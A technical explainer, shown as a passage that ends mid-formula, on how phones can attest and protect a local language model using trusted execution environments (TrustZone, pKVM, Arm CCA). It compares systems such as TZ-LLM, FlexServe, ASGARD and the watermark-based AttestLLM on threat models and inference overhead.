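# Verifying an on-device language model from inside a trusted execution environment without slowing inference

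## What is being verified, and what does a trusted execution environment do?

Phones and other client devices can now run a language model locally, without sending the user's text to a server. Attestation means producing and checking evidence about what software or model a device is running. For a local model, a natural place to check this evidence is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor and its memory that the device's ordinary operating system cannot read or alter. But a TEE usually has little memory, and a language model has billions of numerical weights. The checker and the model also share a processor and memory, so checking often slows the model.

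Suppose a phone maker sells a handset with a built-in assistant, using a model its engineers have compressed and tuned to the chip. A reseller buys a few hundred of these phones, replaces the model, and resells them under the maker's brand. Buyers see the same assistant app and can't tell that the model has changed. If the new model is slow or gives dangerous advice, they complain to the maker. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a checking system for billion-parameter models designed around this threat. The paper identifies two harms to the maker: an unapproved model exploits hardware that the maker paid to optimise, and the maker's reputation suffers. Because the maker no longer has the phone, it wants the device itself to detect the swap and block the new model from running.

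### Two sides of one phone

*RFC 9397*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Pei, Tschofenig and colleagues, defines a trusted execution environment (TEE) as one that prevents outside code from tampering with the code inside it and from reading or tampering with the data that the inside code uses. The device's main operating system, such as Android or iOS, and ordinary apps run in the rich execution environment (REE). Language models normally run there too, because the REE has the large memory and fast accelerators.

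Pei and colleagues also describe "hybrid devices", in which one party administers the REE and a different, remote party administers the TEE. The reseller's phone is such a device. The reseller can do almost anything with the REE, while the maker still controls the TEE through code and keys that it installed before the sale. Without that split, the reseller could delete any check placed on the phone.

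Most phones use Arm processors, and Arm's version of a trusted execution environment is TrustZone. Arm's *Learn the architecture* (2020) describes two "worlds" on one chip. The normal world runs the REE. The trusted world, which many authors call the secure world, runs a small operating system and a few services such as key management. Having less code there leaves fewer bugs for an attacker to exploit. The hardware separates the worlds by restricting normal-world software to memory marked as non-secure, while secure-world software can reach both secure and non-secure memory.

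That asymmetry helps a checker, since a program in the secure world can in principle read a model's weights in place, but it is also a hazard. *ASTER* (Kuhne, Sridhara et al., 2024) describes a Qualcomm interface that let a trusted app map all of the normal world's memory into its own address space, so an attacker who broke into a single buggy trusted app gained control of the whole phone.

Across the two worlds run four levels of privilege, which Arm calls exception levels:

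- EL0, the lowest, holds apps and most of Android outside the kernel.
- EL1 holds the operating system's kernel, which in Android is Linux.
- EL2 holds a hypervisor, a program that divides the machine among several operating systems.
- EL3 holds the most privileged firmware, including the secure monitor that switches the processor between worlds.

EL0 and EL1 exist in both worlds. The secure world has an EL2 only on some newer chips, and EL3 is always secure. To move from the normal world to the secure one, software triggers an exception that takes the processor up to EL3. The secure monitor, which runs there, flips the bit that records the current world. It also saves the registers of the world it is leaving and restores those of the other, because the processor has only one copy of most registers. Every switch between worlds goes through these steps, so a design that switches often runs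 slower.

Memory is a tighter constraint. Zhang and colleagues put the secure memory of an on-device TrustZone at 10–32 MB. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model with 8-bit weights needs 7.5 GB, according to Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *FlexServe*, a system for protected inference on phones. That is more than two hundred times the secure memory available. Wu and colleagues attribute the shortage to TrustZone hardware, which can mark only a handful of regions as secure (eight, for example), each of which must be physically contiguous. Phone makers therefore reserve a small, fixed amount at boot. Android's *Why AVF?* also cites this rigidity as a reason to go beyond TrustZone, and adds that two domains are too coarse when many services need isolation from one another.

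### A larger enclave from a hypervisor

Android's alternative to TrustZone is the protected kernel-based virtual machine (pKVM), a hypervisor that creates isolated virtual machines beside the main operating system. An enclave is one isolated program or small virtual machine that runs as a TEE. With pKVM, an enclave can be far larger than the fixed amount of memory reserved for TrustZone.

Android's *AVF architecture* describes how pKVM isolates a protected virtual machine's memory. At boot, trusted kernel code starts at EL2 and installs pKVM there. The Linux kernel then drops to EL1, and pKVM treats it as untrusted from then on. Every memory address the kernel uses now passes through a second translation table, which only pKVM can edit. When Android starts a protected virtual machine, it donates memory pages to that machine, and pKVM removes those pages from Android's table so that any later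 attempt by Android to access them fails. A separate hardware unit applies the same restriction to devices that read memory without going through the processor. When the virtual machine stops, pKVM wipes the pages and returns them to Android.

Zhang and colleagues ran their checker in a pKVM enclave with 512 MB of memory, at least sixteen times the amount they report for TrustZone. A model with several billion parameters still does not fit in that enclave.

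Unlike TrustZone, Android defines the protected virtual machine and the main system as mutually distrusting, so each is isolated from the other. The virtual machine cannot read the model's memory directly, and something outside has to copy the weights to it or share them with it. The virtual machine also does not control its own processor time. Android's scheduler runs its threads like those of any other program and may interrupt them, and the virtual machine cannot prevent this. A hostile kernel could therefore deny a checker processor time without reading its secrets. A design has to treat a missing response from the checker as a failure, and some component outside the kernel's control has to enforce that.

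A pKVM enclave still depends on TrustZone. According to Android, current chips cannot function without it, and Kuhne and colleagues note that secure-world code can still access all normal-world memory, including that of protected virtual machines. A bug in this more privileged code can defeat the hypervisor's protection.

### Attester, verifier, relying party

*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the usual vocabulary for attestation. The attester is the device under examination, and it produces evidence about itself. The verifier compares that evidence with reference values, the known-good measurements that a manufacturer typically supplies, and issues a result. The relying party, such as a bank's server, uses the result to decide whether to deal with the device. Inside the attester, *RFC 9334* separates the attesting environment, which takes the measurements, from the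 target environment, which is measured. This separation matters because if the software around a swapped model could measure itself, it would report whatever the reseller had programmed.

One machine may hold several of these roles, and in a purely local check the phone holds all of them. Its TEE measures the model in the REE, compares the measurement with a secret reference, then lets inference continue or resets the phone. The check sends nothing over a network and needs no signature. The closest precedent in *RFC 9334* is a hardware watchdog, a timer in a protected chip that forces a reboot unless it keeps receiving fresh proof of the system's health. However, nobody outside the phone learns the result. The maker may have good reason to expect a phone with the wrong model to stop working, but it has no record that any particular phone passed.

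If the maker, the user's employer or an online service wants such a record, the device has to send evidence that a remote party can trust. Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways to do this. In the passport model, the device gets a result from the verifier and presents it to relying parties. In the background-check model, the device gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier.

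Either way the evidence needs protection against forgery and replay. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the common form as a signature over two items:

attestation = Sign(hash of the code, nonce)

The hardware keeps the signing key secret. The hash is a short fingerprint that identifies the program inside the TEE and covers nothing else. The nonce is a random number that the verifier has just chosen, so an old attestation will not pass for a new one. A server that accepts the signature can conclude that genuine hardware is running a known checker, but it has to rely on that checker's reports for anything about the model in the REE.

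Attestation on phones can be unreliable. Kuhne and colleagues observe that TrustZone has no hardware-based attestation of its own. Software in the secure world writes the attestation reports, so an attacker who has taken over that software can write false ones. Arm's newer Confidential Computing Architecture measures a virtual machine's memory with hardware support, but in 2024 Kuhne and colleagues had to test their design on a simulator because they had no chips that supported it.

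*RFC 9334* describes a use case in which a manufacturer's server releases a machine-learning model, or the key to decrypt one, only to a device whose protected environment has passed attestation. This keeps the model secret from the device's owner but does not establish which model the device later runs.

### Four claims that sound alike

"The model passed verification" can mean that the model is authorised, that its weights are unaltered, that the device computed correctly, or that a given answer came from that model. Each claim requires different evidence and must hold against a different adversary.

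The reseller's swap violates the first. To test whether a model is authorised, a checker only has to distinguish the vendor's models from all others, for example by a secret mark in the weights or activations, as AttestLLM does. The adversary holds the device and wants to run something else on it. Zhang and colleagues assume that the adversary knows the method but not the secret keys, and cannot manipulate the TEE. They also assume that the operating system is trustworthy and will report changes to the memory pages holding the model. Verified boot partly supports this assumption, because the phone checks the kernel image before starting it. But an attacker can still compromise the kernel after boot. Wu and colleagues design for that case, citing 9,756 published Linux vulnerabilities.

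Someone may instead keep the vendor's model and change part of it, perhaps retraining a few layers so that it stops refusing certain requests. Whether a mark still decodes afterwards depends on the mark and the change, and a scheme that tolerates small disturbances may fail to detect a small attack. The claim that the weights are unaltered is stricter. To check it, the verifier must compare every bit of the weights with the golden model, which is its own unaltered copy, or compare a hash of the weights with the golden model's hash. Here the adversary is anyone who can write to the model's file or memory, such as malware with kernel privileges. Unaltered weights are authorised if the golden model was, but authorised weights may differ from the golden model, since a vendor may well have authorised several versions.

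A model can produce wrong output even when its weights are exactly right. Cai, Tian and colleagues (2026) report a case with no attacker involved in *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?* They ran a quantised version of Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, on several phones using the inference program llama.cpp. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 13.6 on the CPU but above 1,000 on the neural processing unit (NPU), a part of the chip built for matrix arithmetic. When they investigated the failure, they found the NPU code reading memory out of bounds. A check of the stored weights would have passed in both runs.

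An adversary who controls the inference program can deliberately cause a similar effect by skipping layers to save power or by attaching an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour. Checking the computation would catch this. But that check alone would show only that the arithmetic was correct for the weights used, so a model substituted by a reseller could still pass.

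The last claim is that the answer on the screen is the one the model produced. Even if the right model computed correctly, other software handles the text before the user reads it. Wu and colleagues run the entire model inside the secure world, but they acknowledge that they cannot stop an attacker from tampering with inputs and outputs when the requesting app runs in the normal world. The adversary could be anything between the model and the user, such as a compromised kernel, the app itself or, for hosted models, an intermediary company.

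Evidence for this claim has to link the model, the input and the output, and evidence that links only some of them is easy to mistake for complete evidence. *AEX* (2026) attests the relation between a request to a hosted model and the output that comes back, to guard against intermediaries that rewrite requests or misrepresent the model. According to its specification, it does not prove the exact model weights. A signed answer can therefore show that a known party issued it without showing which weights produced it.

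### Where a language model spends its time

Whether a check slows a language model depends on what is limiting the model's speed at the time. The model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once and stores intermediate results, called the KV cache. In decoding, it generates the answer one token at a time, and each token depends on all those before it. Once the model is in memory, prefill accounts for most of the time to first token, which is the wait between submitting a prompt and seeing the first output.

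The two phases run at very different speeds. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fully On-Device GUI Agents with Mobile NPUs*, measured a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on a phone's NPU at 1,473 tokens per second in prefill and 17.9 in decoding. The time for a whole response is roughly

response time ≈ prefill time + (number of answer tokens × time per token)

At those rates, a 128-token prompt takes under a tenth of a second to process and a 200-token answer takes about eleven seconds to generate, so decoding accounts for nearly all of the wait in a conversation. A check that delays prefill would matter more for an agent that reads long screens and replies with a single tap.

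Decoding is slow because of memory traffic. As *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) explains for mobile CPUs, the processor has to load all of the model's weights from main memory for every token it generates, since its caches are far too small to hold them. Prefill processes all of the prompt's tokens in one pass over the weights, so the processor does much more arithmetic per byte loaded than in decoding, where each pass serves only one token. Servers reduce the memory traffic per token by decoding for many users in the same pass, but a phone normally handles one request at a time, as *MNN-AECS* (2025) notes.

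Seven billion weights at four bits each occupy 3.5 GB. Cai and colleagues measured a memory bandwidth of 57–60 GB per second for the CPU and GPU of a Xiaomi 15. Because generating each token requires reading all the weights, that bandwidth limits the phone to about 16 or 17 tokens per second. Running the 4-bit Qwen2.5-7B on the phone's CPU, llama.cpp generated 13.2 tokens per second, not far below that limit.

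The CPU, GPU, NPU and checker all share the same main memory. A check that reread every weight for each token would double the memory traffic and roughly halve the speed, even if it did little arithmetic. Rereading the weights once every hundred tokens would add about one per cent to the traffic. Designing a fast check is therefore largely a matter of limiting how many bytes it moves and how often.

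Papers in this field usually report the slowdown from checking as latency overhead, the extra time per generated token as a percentage of the time without checking. Users are more likely to think in throughput, the number of tokens per second. If checking increases the time per token by a fraction x, throughput falls to 1/(1 + x) of its former value, so a 100% latency overhead means a 50% drop in throughput.

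Zhang and colleagues report an average latency overhead of 9.3% for models with 4-bit weights. Since 1/1.093 is 0.915, that means 8.5% fewer tokens per second. On a phone that generates 13.2 tokens per second, the same overhead would reduce the rate to about 12.1 and lengthen a 200-token answer from 15.2 seconds to 16.6. For 8-bit models, the average overhead is 8.3%, or 7.7% fewer tokens per second. They describe the system as working "without compromising inference throughput", which slightly overstates their results.

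## Why not run the whole model inside the trusted environment?

TEE-shielded inference runs a model, or its sensitive parts, inside the TEE. If the whole model ran there, the device could hash the weights once as they loaded and compare the result with the golden model's hash. It could then rely on the hardware to keep other software away until the session ended, so nobody could swap a layer between the check and its use. The inference program would also run inside the TEE, so an attacker would have to break into the TEE to skip layers or attach an adapter. AttestLLM has to keep checking its model because the model runs where other software can reach it.

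### What the secure world lacks

To run a 7.5 GB model in 32 MB of secure memory, a program has to split the weights into at least 235 segments. It copies in one segment, computes with it, then overwrites it with the next. During decoding, the program repeats the whole cycle for every token, each time spending time on copying, switching between the normal and secure worlds, and often decryption.

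Reserving more memory at boot would avoid this but leave less for everything else on the phone. Wu and colleagues found 8.83 GB of a 16 GB OnePlus 12 already in use straight after startup. When they reserved 8 GB of their test board's memory for the secure world, a database in the normal world fell from 1,546 transactions per second to 883. Allocating the memory only when the model runs is slow because the operating system must first move other data to free one contiguous block. Allocating 8 GB this way took 6.44 seconds, compared with 0.56 seconds for an ordinary allocation.

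The secure world usually has no access to the NPU either. Phone makers assign it to the normal world, where other apps need it, and its driver cannot easily switch it between the two worlds. Wu and colleagues ran a 128-token prompt through an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and measured 30.06 seconds of computation on the CPU in the secure world, compared with 1.94 seconds with the NPU in the normal world.

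Running without an accelerator mainly lengthens the wait before the first word, because it slows decoding much less than prefill. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TZ-LLM*, a system for running language models inside TrustZone, found that their board's NPU made prefill 12.5 times faster but decoding only 1.3 times faster. This is consistent with memory traffic limiting decoding speed.

### How large the penalty can get

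Zhang and colleagues used the segment-by-segment method as the baseline for AttestLLM. They tested six models of one to 15 billion parameters on an eight-core Arm device with 16 GB of memory. Compared with running the same models in the REE, the method increased latency by an average of 472.8% with 4-bit weights and 626.3% with 8-bit weights, so each token took 5.7 or 7.3 times as long. With the 4-bit overhead, a phone that normally decodes 13.2 tokens per second would slow to 2.3, and a 200-token answer would take 87 seconds instead of 15. Energy use per token rose by 87.8% for the 4-bit models and 247.2% for the 8-bit models. The 8-bit models probably did worse because they have twice as many bytes to bring in.

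Xiong, Sun and colleagues report a far larger slowdown in *LoRO*, where running the whole model in the TEE multiplied latency by 112. They attribute this to paging, the constant movement of data into and out of secure memory, which they say is typically capped at 128 MB. Their experiments covered both TrustZone and Intel's SGX, an older enclave technology for PC and server processors.

Zhang and colleagues' slowdown is 15 to 20 times smaller than that, but both numbers depend on the test setup. A slowdown compares the protected run with the unprotected one, so it grows when the protected run has little memory or the unprotected run has a fast accelerator. On Wu and colleagues' board, losing the NPU alone multiplied prefill computation time by 15. The newer systems also use different boards, models and baselines, so their percentages can't be used to rank them.

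### TZ-LLM: loading each layer just before it is needed

TZ-LLM avoids the segment cycle by borrowing enough secure memory for the whole model. Wang and colleagues report that a naive version of this adds 11.6 seconds before the first token with an 8-bit Llama-3-8B on an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a small development board. Of that delay, starting the inference program took 2.3 seconds, allocating memory took up to 4.2, and decryption took 0.9. Reading from flash storage accounted for most of the rest. Processing a 512-token prompt on the CPU then took another 164 seconds.

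They hide most of the loading time behind the computation. A transformer uses its weights in a fixed order, so the program always knows which ones it will need next. Each group of weights goes through five steps:

1. The secure world's operating system asks Linux for a block of memory directly after the previous one, and checks that the address Linux returns really is adjacent.
2. Linux reads the encrypted weights from flash straight into that block, which is still ordinary memory.
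3. The TEE extends its secure region over the block, which shuts Linux out.
4. The inference program, running as a trusted app, decrypts the weights.
5. The CPU and NPU compute with them while later groups go through the earlier steps.

If a computation becomes ready while the CPU is busy allocating or decrypting, the scheduler interrupts that work to run the computation. All the weights stay in secure memory throughout decoding. After the model answers, the system releases memory starting with the last layers, so the early layers may still be loaded when the next prompt arrives.

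The NPU's normal driver depends on some 60,000 lines of code and takes 32 milliseconds to restart whenever the NPU switches between the normal and secure worlds. Wang and colleagues leave scheduling and power management to that driver and put only the part that launches jobs, about 1,000 lines, inside the TEE. To run a protected job, the TEE places an empty placeholder in the normal driver's queue. When the placeholder reaches the front, the TEE blocks the normal world from controlling the NPU, waits for any running job to finish, and then lets the NPU read secure memory. If the TEE granted access without waiting, a job planted by a hostile kernel could copy the weights out.

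The tests covered four 8-bit models of 1.1 to 8 billion parameters. Time to first token was 5.2–28.3% longer, and decoding 1.3–4.9% slower, than in a normal-world version that also loads its weights from flash. Compared with a model already in ordinary memory, the overhead on time to first token was 2.5 to 3.7 times for a set of short chat prompts, and reached 8.5 times in the worst case. For longer prompts, such as chats to summarise or screens to operate, it was only 8.1–21.2%, because there was enough computation to overlap with the loading. Wang and colleagues regard a permanently loaded model as impractical on a phone because of the memory it ties up, but the comparison with one is relevant for a vendor that does keep its model loaded.

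TZ-LLM's stated aim is to keep the weights secret, so it describes verification only briefly. Secure boot verifies the trusted operating system, the small NPU driver and the inference program. The TEE verifies the model file with checksums, because a malicious kernel could return forged data. The paper does not specify the type of checksum. A simple checksum catches accidental corruption, but an attacker can compute a matching one for a forged file. To verify the model, the TEE needs a cryptographic hash or authentication code, with a reference value or key that the kernel cannot change.

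### FlexServe: letting the kernel manage memory it cannot read

TZ-LLM still has to assemble one contiguous block of memory. Wu and colleagues' FlexServe removes that requirement by protecting individual pages, wherever they are. A small monitor at EL2 hides each protected page from the kernel with a second translation table, as pKVM does. The kernel still sets how much memory the model may have and can request some back. The inference program in the secure world then selects which pages to release, and the system wipes them before returning them. Allocating 8 GB takes 0.57 seconds, about the same as an ordinary allocation.

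FlexServe reuses the phone's ordinary NPU driver but isolates its code and data from the kernel while a protected job runs. Switching the NPU between modes takes 0.21 milliseconds. When no protected inference has run for a while, code at EL3 stores a hash of the monitor and turns off the extra address translation so that it doesn't slow other apps. Before turning protection on again, the EL3 code checks the monitor against the hash. Restarting takes about three milliseconds.

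On a NanoPC-T6 development board with 8-bit models of up to eight billion parameters, FlexServe decoded 0.57–6.29% fewer tokens per second than unprotected inference, with an average of 3.01%. With no weights cached, its prefill was on average 1.85 times faster than Wu and colleagues' own optimised TrustZone version, which overlaps loading with computation, as TZ-LLM does, but must find contiguous memory. The two performed about equally when memory was free, but the gap grew to as much as threefold as other software filled the memory. Storage is now the main bottleneck, because reading 8 GB takes 3.27 seconds, while processing a 128-token prompt takes 2.83 seconds.

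FlexServe mostly verifies software at loading. Secure boot checks the monitor and the secure world's operating system, and that operating system checks the vendor's signature on the inference program. The program decrypts the encrypted weights, but the paper describes no separate check of their contents. Decryption alone doesn't ensure that the weights are unchanged, because with many common encryption methods, an altered file decrypts to altered weights without an error.

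The program also signs each answer, together with hashes of the request and the response. Wu and colleagues say this guarantees that the response came from the specific input and weights. But a request identifies the model only by an index number, so the signature shows only that the trusted program answered with whatever it had loaded under that number. A remote party needs other evidence that the weights were right. Fixing this seems to require little extra computation, since the TEE already processes every byte of the weights to decrypt them. Authenticated encryption, which rejects altered data, would check the weights during decryption, and including their hash in the signed answer would let the remote party identify which model had run.

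### Virtual machines instead of TrustZone

*ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) puts the neural network in a pKVM enclave and gives that enclave direct access to the NPU. The enclave runs its own Linux kernel, so the chip maker's closed NPU software works there unmodified. This is an advantage over TrustZone, where the secure world's specialised operating system cannot run such software as it is. The design also requires no changes to the firmware at EL3.

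ASGARD checks more than the TrustZone systems before the model runs. Its enclave starts only if the platform is genuine, the bootloader is locked, and the model provider has signed the enclave's software image. On first use, the enclave proves its identity to the provider's server with a key tied to the hardware, then receives the model over an encrypted connection. The provider therefore chooses the weights and knows which program will run them. The enclave later stores the model in ordinary flash, sealed with a secret that only this enclave can obtain. Such sealing normally exposes any alteration, but by itself it does not stop someone from restoring an older sealed copy, which matters if the provider has withdrawn a faulty version.

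The remaining overhead comes mainly from interruptions. Whenever the NPU reaches an operation it does not support, it signals the processor, and control passes out of the enclave to the main operating system and back. Moon and colleagues rearrange the computation to reduce these exits. In their best case, a small object-detection network, they cut the exits from 13 to two, and the protected version ran 1.36% faster than the unprotected one. They tested object-detection and text-understanding networks for mobile devices, so the result does not carry over directly to a multi-gigabyte model that generates one token at a time. Wu and colleagues add that an enclave with its own kernel uses extra memory, and that the virtualisation slows other apps even when no model is running, by an average of 2.46% in their measurements.

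The realms of Arm's Confidential Computing Architecture (CCA) are similar hardware-isolated virtual machines, and can be as large as the system's memory allows. In Siby, Abdollahi and colleagues' *GUARANTEE* (2024), a realm first proves to the model provider what software it started with, and the provider then sends the model. The prototype left out this proof, called attestation, because Arm's simulator did not support it. Running a 16 MB image-recognition model took 361.6 million instructions in a realm and 222.2 million in an ordinary virtual machine, a ratio of a little over 1.6, though the paper's summary puts it at about 1.7.

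Much of the same team later tested a wider range of models and got a lower figure. *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (Abdollahi, Maheri et al., 2025) reports 17–22% more instructions for eight models, including 18% for the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama. These counts also come from the simulator, which counts instructions correctly but does not reproduce the behaviour of caches and memory, and the paper warns against reading them as the overhead on a real chip. This matters especially for language models, because a processor that spends most of its time waiting for weights may execute the extra instructions with little delay, or may lose far more time than the count suggests. Realms also could not yet use an NPU or GPU.

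### Hiding weights is a different aim

In another family of systems, the normal world's accelerator does the heavy matrix multiplications on disguised data, while the TEE does the light operations and removes the disguise from the results (*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, 2026).

A simple version adds a secret mask M to the weights W. The accelerator receives only the sum, and multiplies it by the input x. The TEE works out Mx and subtracts it:

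(W + M)x − Mx = Wx

Computing Mx for an arbitrary mask M takes as much work as computing Wx, so the TEE would save no work. LoRO therefore builds each mask from two thin matrices, M = AB, so the TEE can compute Bx and then multiply the result by A. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix and a mask of rank 8 (sizes chosen for illustration), that takes about 65,000 multiplications instead of 16.8 million. Xiong and colleagues also reuse a few such factors across all layers, which cuts the secure memory needed from gigabytes to tens of megabytes. They report an average latency of 1.49 times that of unprotected inference. *SLIM*, by Wang, Guan and colleagues, instead lets disguised values pass through several layers before returning to the TEE, and reports speeds up to 13.8 times those of earlier obfuscation schemes.

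Both papers aim to stop people from copying the model. In the scheme above, the TEE would not detect a wrong product from the accelerator, because it would simply subtract the mask from the wrong number, so verifying the product takes an additional test. Whether such schemes keep the weights secret is also disputed, since Xiong and colleagues broke several earlier ones by comparing disguised weights with those of public models. A vendor that publishes its weights and only wants proof that they are running unaltered gains nothing from masking them.

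### Which devices could do this now?

CCA needs new chips. In 2025, Abdollahi and colleagues knew of no hardware that supported it. In a paper for an April 2026 conference, Wang and colleagues wrote that hardware for confidential virtual machines was still unavailable on mobile devices.

pKVM is software and runs on older processors. Moon and colleagues used a Rockchip board with an Armv8.2 chip, and Zhang and colleagues ran their enclave on an Android 13 device. A phone has it only if the maker installs it at boot, however, and the owner of a locked phone cannot add it afterwards. In the version that Moon and colleagues extended, pKVM also left every accelerator with the main operating system. A phone with that version could host a small checker, but a language model in the enclave would have to run on the CPU. For phones on sale in late 2026, then, a vendor can plan around pKVM model by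 model, while the published case for CCA still rests on simulation.

### When the TEE beats periodic checking

Zhang and colleagues compared AttestLLM with the segment-by-segment method, which is now a weak baseline. TZ-LLM and FlexServe have smaller reported slowdowns during decoding than AttestLLM's average latency overhead of 8.3–9.3%. They also protect every token instead of sampling, but their overhead is higher before the first token.

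By a rough estimate that mixes results from different boards, FlexServe's average slowdown would add about half a second to a 200-token answer generated at 13.2 tokens per second, and AttestLLM's would add about 1.4 seconds. Running inside the TEE is therefore faster overall if it delays the first token by less than about 0.9 seconds. A model already cached in protected memory could meet that limit. An eight-billion-parameter model that has to be loaded from storage probably could not, if the alternative is a copy already loaded in the REE. For an 800-token answer, the limit rises to nearly four seconds.

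The choice should depend more on the threat than on a time difference of a second or two. AttestLLM assumes an honest operating system, whereas TZ-LLM, FlexServe and ASGARD assume that an attacker may control it. If a compromised kernel is a realistic danger, running the model inside the TEE is the better choice even if it is somewhat slower, provided the system also authenticates the weights as they load.

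Running the whole model inside the TEE is less effective against the reseller, who could leave the authorised model idle there and point the assistant app at a replacement in the REE. Signed answers help only if someone checks them, and Wu and colleagues concede that a compromised kernel could alter an app so that it skips the check. A remote server or another trusted app can insist on a valid signature, but a buyer looking at the screen has no way to require one. AttestLLM is designed to detect an unauthorised model running in the REE and stop it.

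Running the whole model in the TEE also requires deep access to the device's software. TZ-LLM changes the secure world's operating system, and FlexServe adds code at EL2 and EL3. In practice, only a phone maker or chip maker can make such changes. Even with that access, the NPU may be an obstacle. Wu and colleagues could not fit their design to the closed software supplied with their board's NPU, so they relied on a community project that had reverse-engineered it. A maker that controls the firmware and driver can reasonably choose the TEE for a model that stays in memory or generates long answers. If the model has to stay in the REE, the small enclave needs a way to identify it without holding all of it.

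## How can a small enclave recognise a model with billions of parameters?

A vendor can make its model recognisable by building a secret signature, called a model watermark, into the weights or the activations. Activations are the numbers that one layer (here, a transformer block) passes to the next. If every layer carries its own signature bits, an enclave can copy in a few layers, decode their bits and compare them with the bits it has stored.

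Researchers first developed model watermarks so that owners could prove a leaked copy was stolen. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) traces the method to Uchida and colleagues, who embedded a signature in the weights of selected layers in 2017, and to the 2019 system DeepSigns, which used the activations. An owner in a dispute has the original model and can use a large server, while a checker on a phone has a few hundred megabytes of memory and has to decide while someone is using the model.

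### A fingerprint in averaged weights

Chen, Fu and colleagues, in *DeepAttest* (2019), adapted watermarking to this setting. They worked with image-recognition networks and tested the check mainly in Intel's SGX enclaves. Each device has its own code, a string of random bits, and will run only a network that carries a "fingerprint" made from that code. The vendor prepares the network in four steps:

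1. It converts the device's code to signs, so that 0 becomes −1 and 1 becomes +1.
2. It generates one random vector per bit (u₁, u₂ and so on), all at right angles to one another. The fingerprint f is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its sign.
3. It picks a layer of the network and averages the weights over the layer's outputs, which leaves a much shorter list, w. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs (sizes chosen for illustration) has 16.8 million weights but only 4,096 averages.
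4. It generates a secret random matrix X, which projects w to a vector as long as f, and then fine-tunes the network until Xw is close to f.

The fine-tuning minimises a loss with two terms:

loss = L₀ + γ × mean squared error between f and Xw

L₀ is the network's ordinary training loss, which keeps it accurate, and γ sets how strongly training pushes the weights towards the fingerprint. Chen and colleagues used γ = 0.1 and five passes over the training data. A large network can reach about the same accuracy with many different weight settings, so training can usually find one that also carries the fingerprint. They made 31 marked versions of each network. The marked versions of VGG16, the largest network, averaged 91.23% accuracy, compared with 91.20% before marking, and those of MobileNet averaged 85.75%, compared with 85.83%.

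To check a network, the enclave copies in the marked layer, averages its weights, multiplies the result by X, and takes the dot product with each of the vectors u₁, u₂ and so on. Because the vectors are at right angles and have length one, each dot product recovers one sign. The paper gives an example with a seven-bit code, 0010111, whose fingerprint is

f = −u₁ − u₂ + u₃ − u₄ + u₅ + u₆ + u₇

The dot product of f with u₁ is −1, with u₂ is −1, with u₃ is +1, and so on. The seven signs convert back to 0010111, so the enclave lets the network run. In a real network the recovered values approximate −1 and +1, and the enclave applies a threshold to turn them into bits. The enclave blocks the network if even one bit is wrong.

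The check takes little computation, mainly two matrix multiplications according to *Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Systems via Hardware/Software Co-design* (2023), a later summary of the work by Chen and colleagues. The enclave still has to read every weight in the marked layers to compute the averages, but those layers make up only about a tenth of each network.

Averaging also discards information. If someone raises one weight and lowers another by the same amount within the same average, w and the fingerprint stay the same. Unmarked layers do not contribute to the fingerprint. *TrustSeed* (Alsharkawy, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a rival check based on test runs, objects for this reason that DeepAttest's mark can confirm ownership but does not guarantee integrity.

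### Why language models needed something else

VGG16 takes up 277 MB. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model with 8-bit weights is about 27 times as large, and marking a larger model takes more computation. DeepAttest's loss includes L₀, so the vendor has to run the entire network on training data and adjust it for every new code. *EmMark* (Zhang and Koushanfar, 2024), which presents a watermark for compressed language models, argues that such training-time methods require too much computation to scale well to large models.

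Quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits so that the model fits on a device, causes a separate problem. Chen and colleagues tested uncompressed networks, in which training can change a weight very slightly. A 4-bit weight has only 16 possible values, so a slight change either disappears in rounding or becomes a jump to the next value, which may be large enough to damage the model.

Zhang and Koushanfar applied SpecMark, an older method that spreads small changes across many weights, to nine language models in 8-bit and 4-bit form. They recovered none of the signature from any model, and perplexity was unchanged, presumably because rounding had erased the mark. They also tried shifting randomly chosen weights by a full quantization step. Every bit of the signature survived, but the perplexity of one 4-bit model with 2.7 billion parameters rose from 14.61 to 27.88.

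EmMark also shifts weights by a full step, but it favours large weights, for which one step is a small relative change. It also favours weights in channels with large activations, because an attacker cannot disturb these without harming the model. Zhang and Koushanfar recovered every watermark bit from models of up to 70 billion parameters, and the watermark barely changed perplexity.

EmMark's signature works well for proving ownership but is less suited to an enclave. EmMark decodes the signature by subtracting the original weights from the marked ones at secret positions, and a 4-bit layer has only 40 of these. Anyone who learned those positions could write the expected values into an unauthorised model and barely affect how it runs. A signature in a layer's output is harder to transplant because the output depends on all the layer's weights.

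### How AttestLLM marks each layer

AttestLLM puts its signature in the output activations. The vendor does all the marking on a server before the phone ships. Farinaz Koushanfar of the University of California San Diego co-wrote DeepAttest, EmMark and AttestLLM. AttestLLM, the newest of the three, keeps DeepAttest's idea of a secret projection but changes almost everything else.

It begins by deciding how many signature bits each layer should carry. Zhang and colleagues run ordinary web text through the model and record each layer's peak activation, the largest absolute value in its output. They treat layers with high peaks as more important to the model's quality and give them fewer bits:

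bits in layer i = total bits × (1/aᵢ) ÷ (1/a₁ + 1/a₂ + … + 1/aₙ)

Here aᵢ is the peak activation of layer i, and n is the number of layers. If a three-layer model has peaks of 10, 20 and 20, and the vendor wants to embed 60 bits, the layers get 30, 15 and 15 bits. In practice the allocation was nearly even, with somewhat fewer bits in the last layers, which matter most for predicting the next token.

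An earlier version of the paper gives the signature length as 20 bits. Zhang and colleagues almost certainly mean an average of 20 bits per layer, because 20 bits shared among the 40 layers of their largest model would leave at least half the layers without a signature bit.

The next step embeds the bits. The vendor selects 64 trigger texts, which it keeps secret, and records the activations that enter each layer when the model reads them. It then adjusts each layer to minimise

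|P·T′(x) − s| + α‖T′ − T‖²

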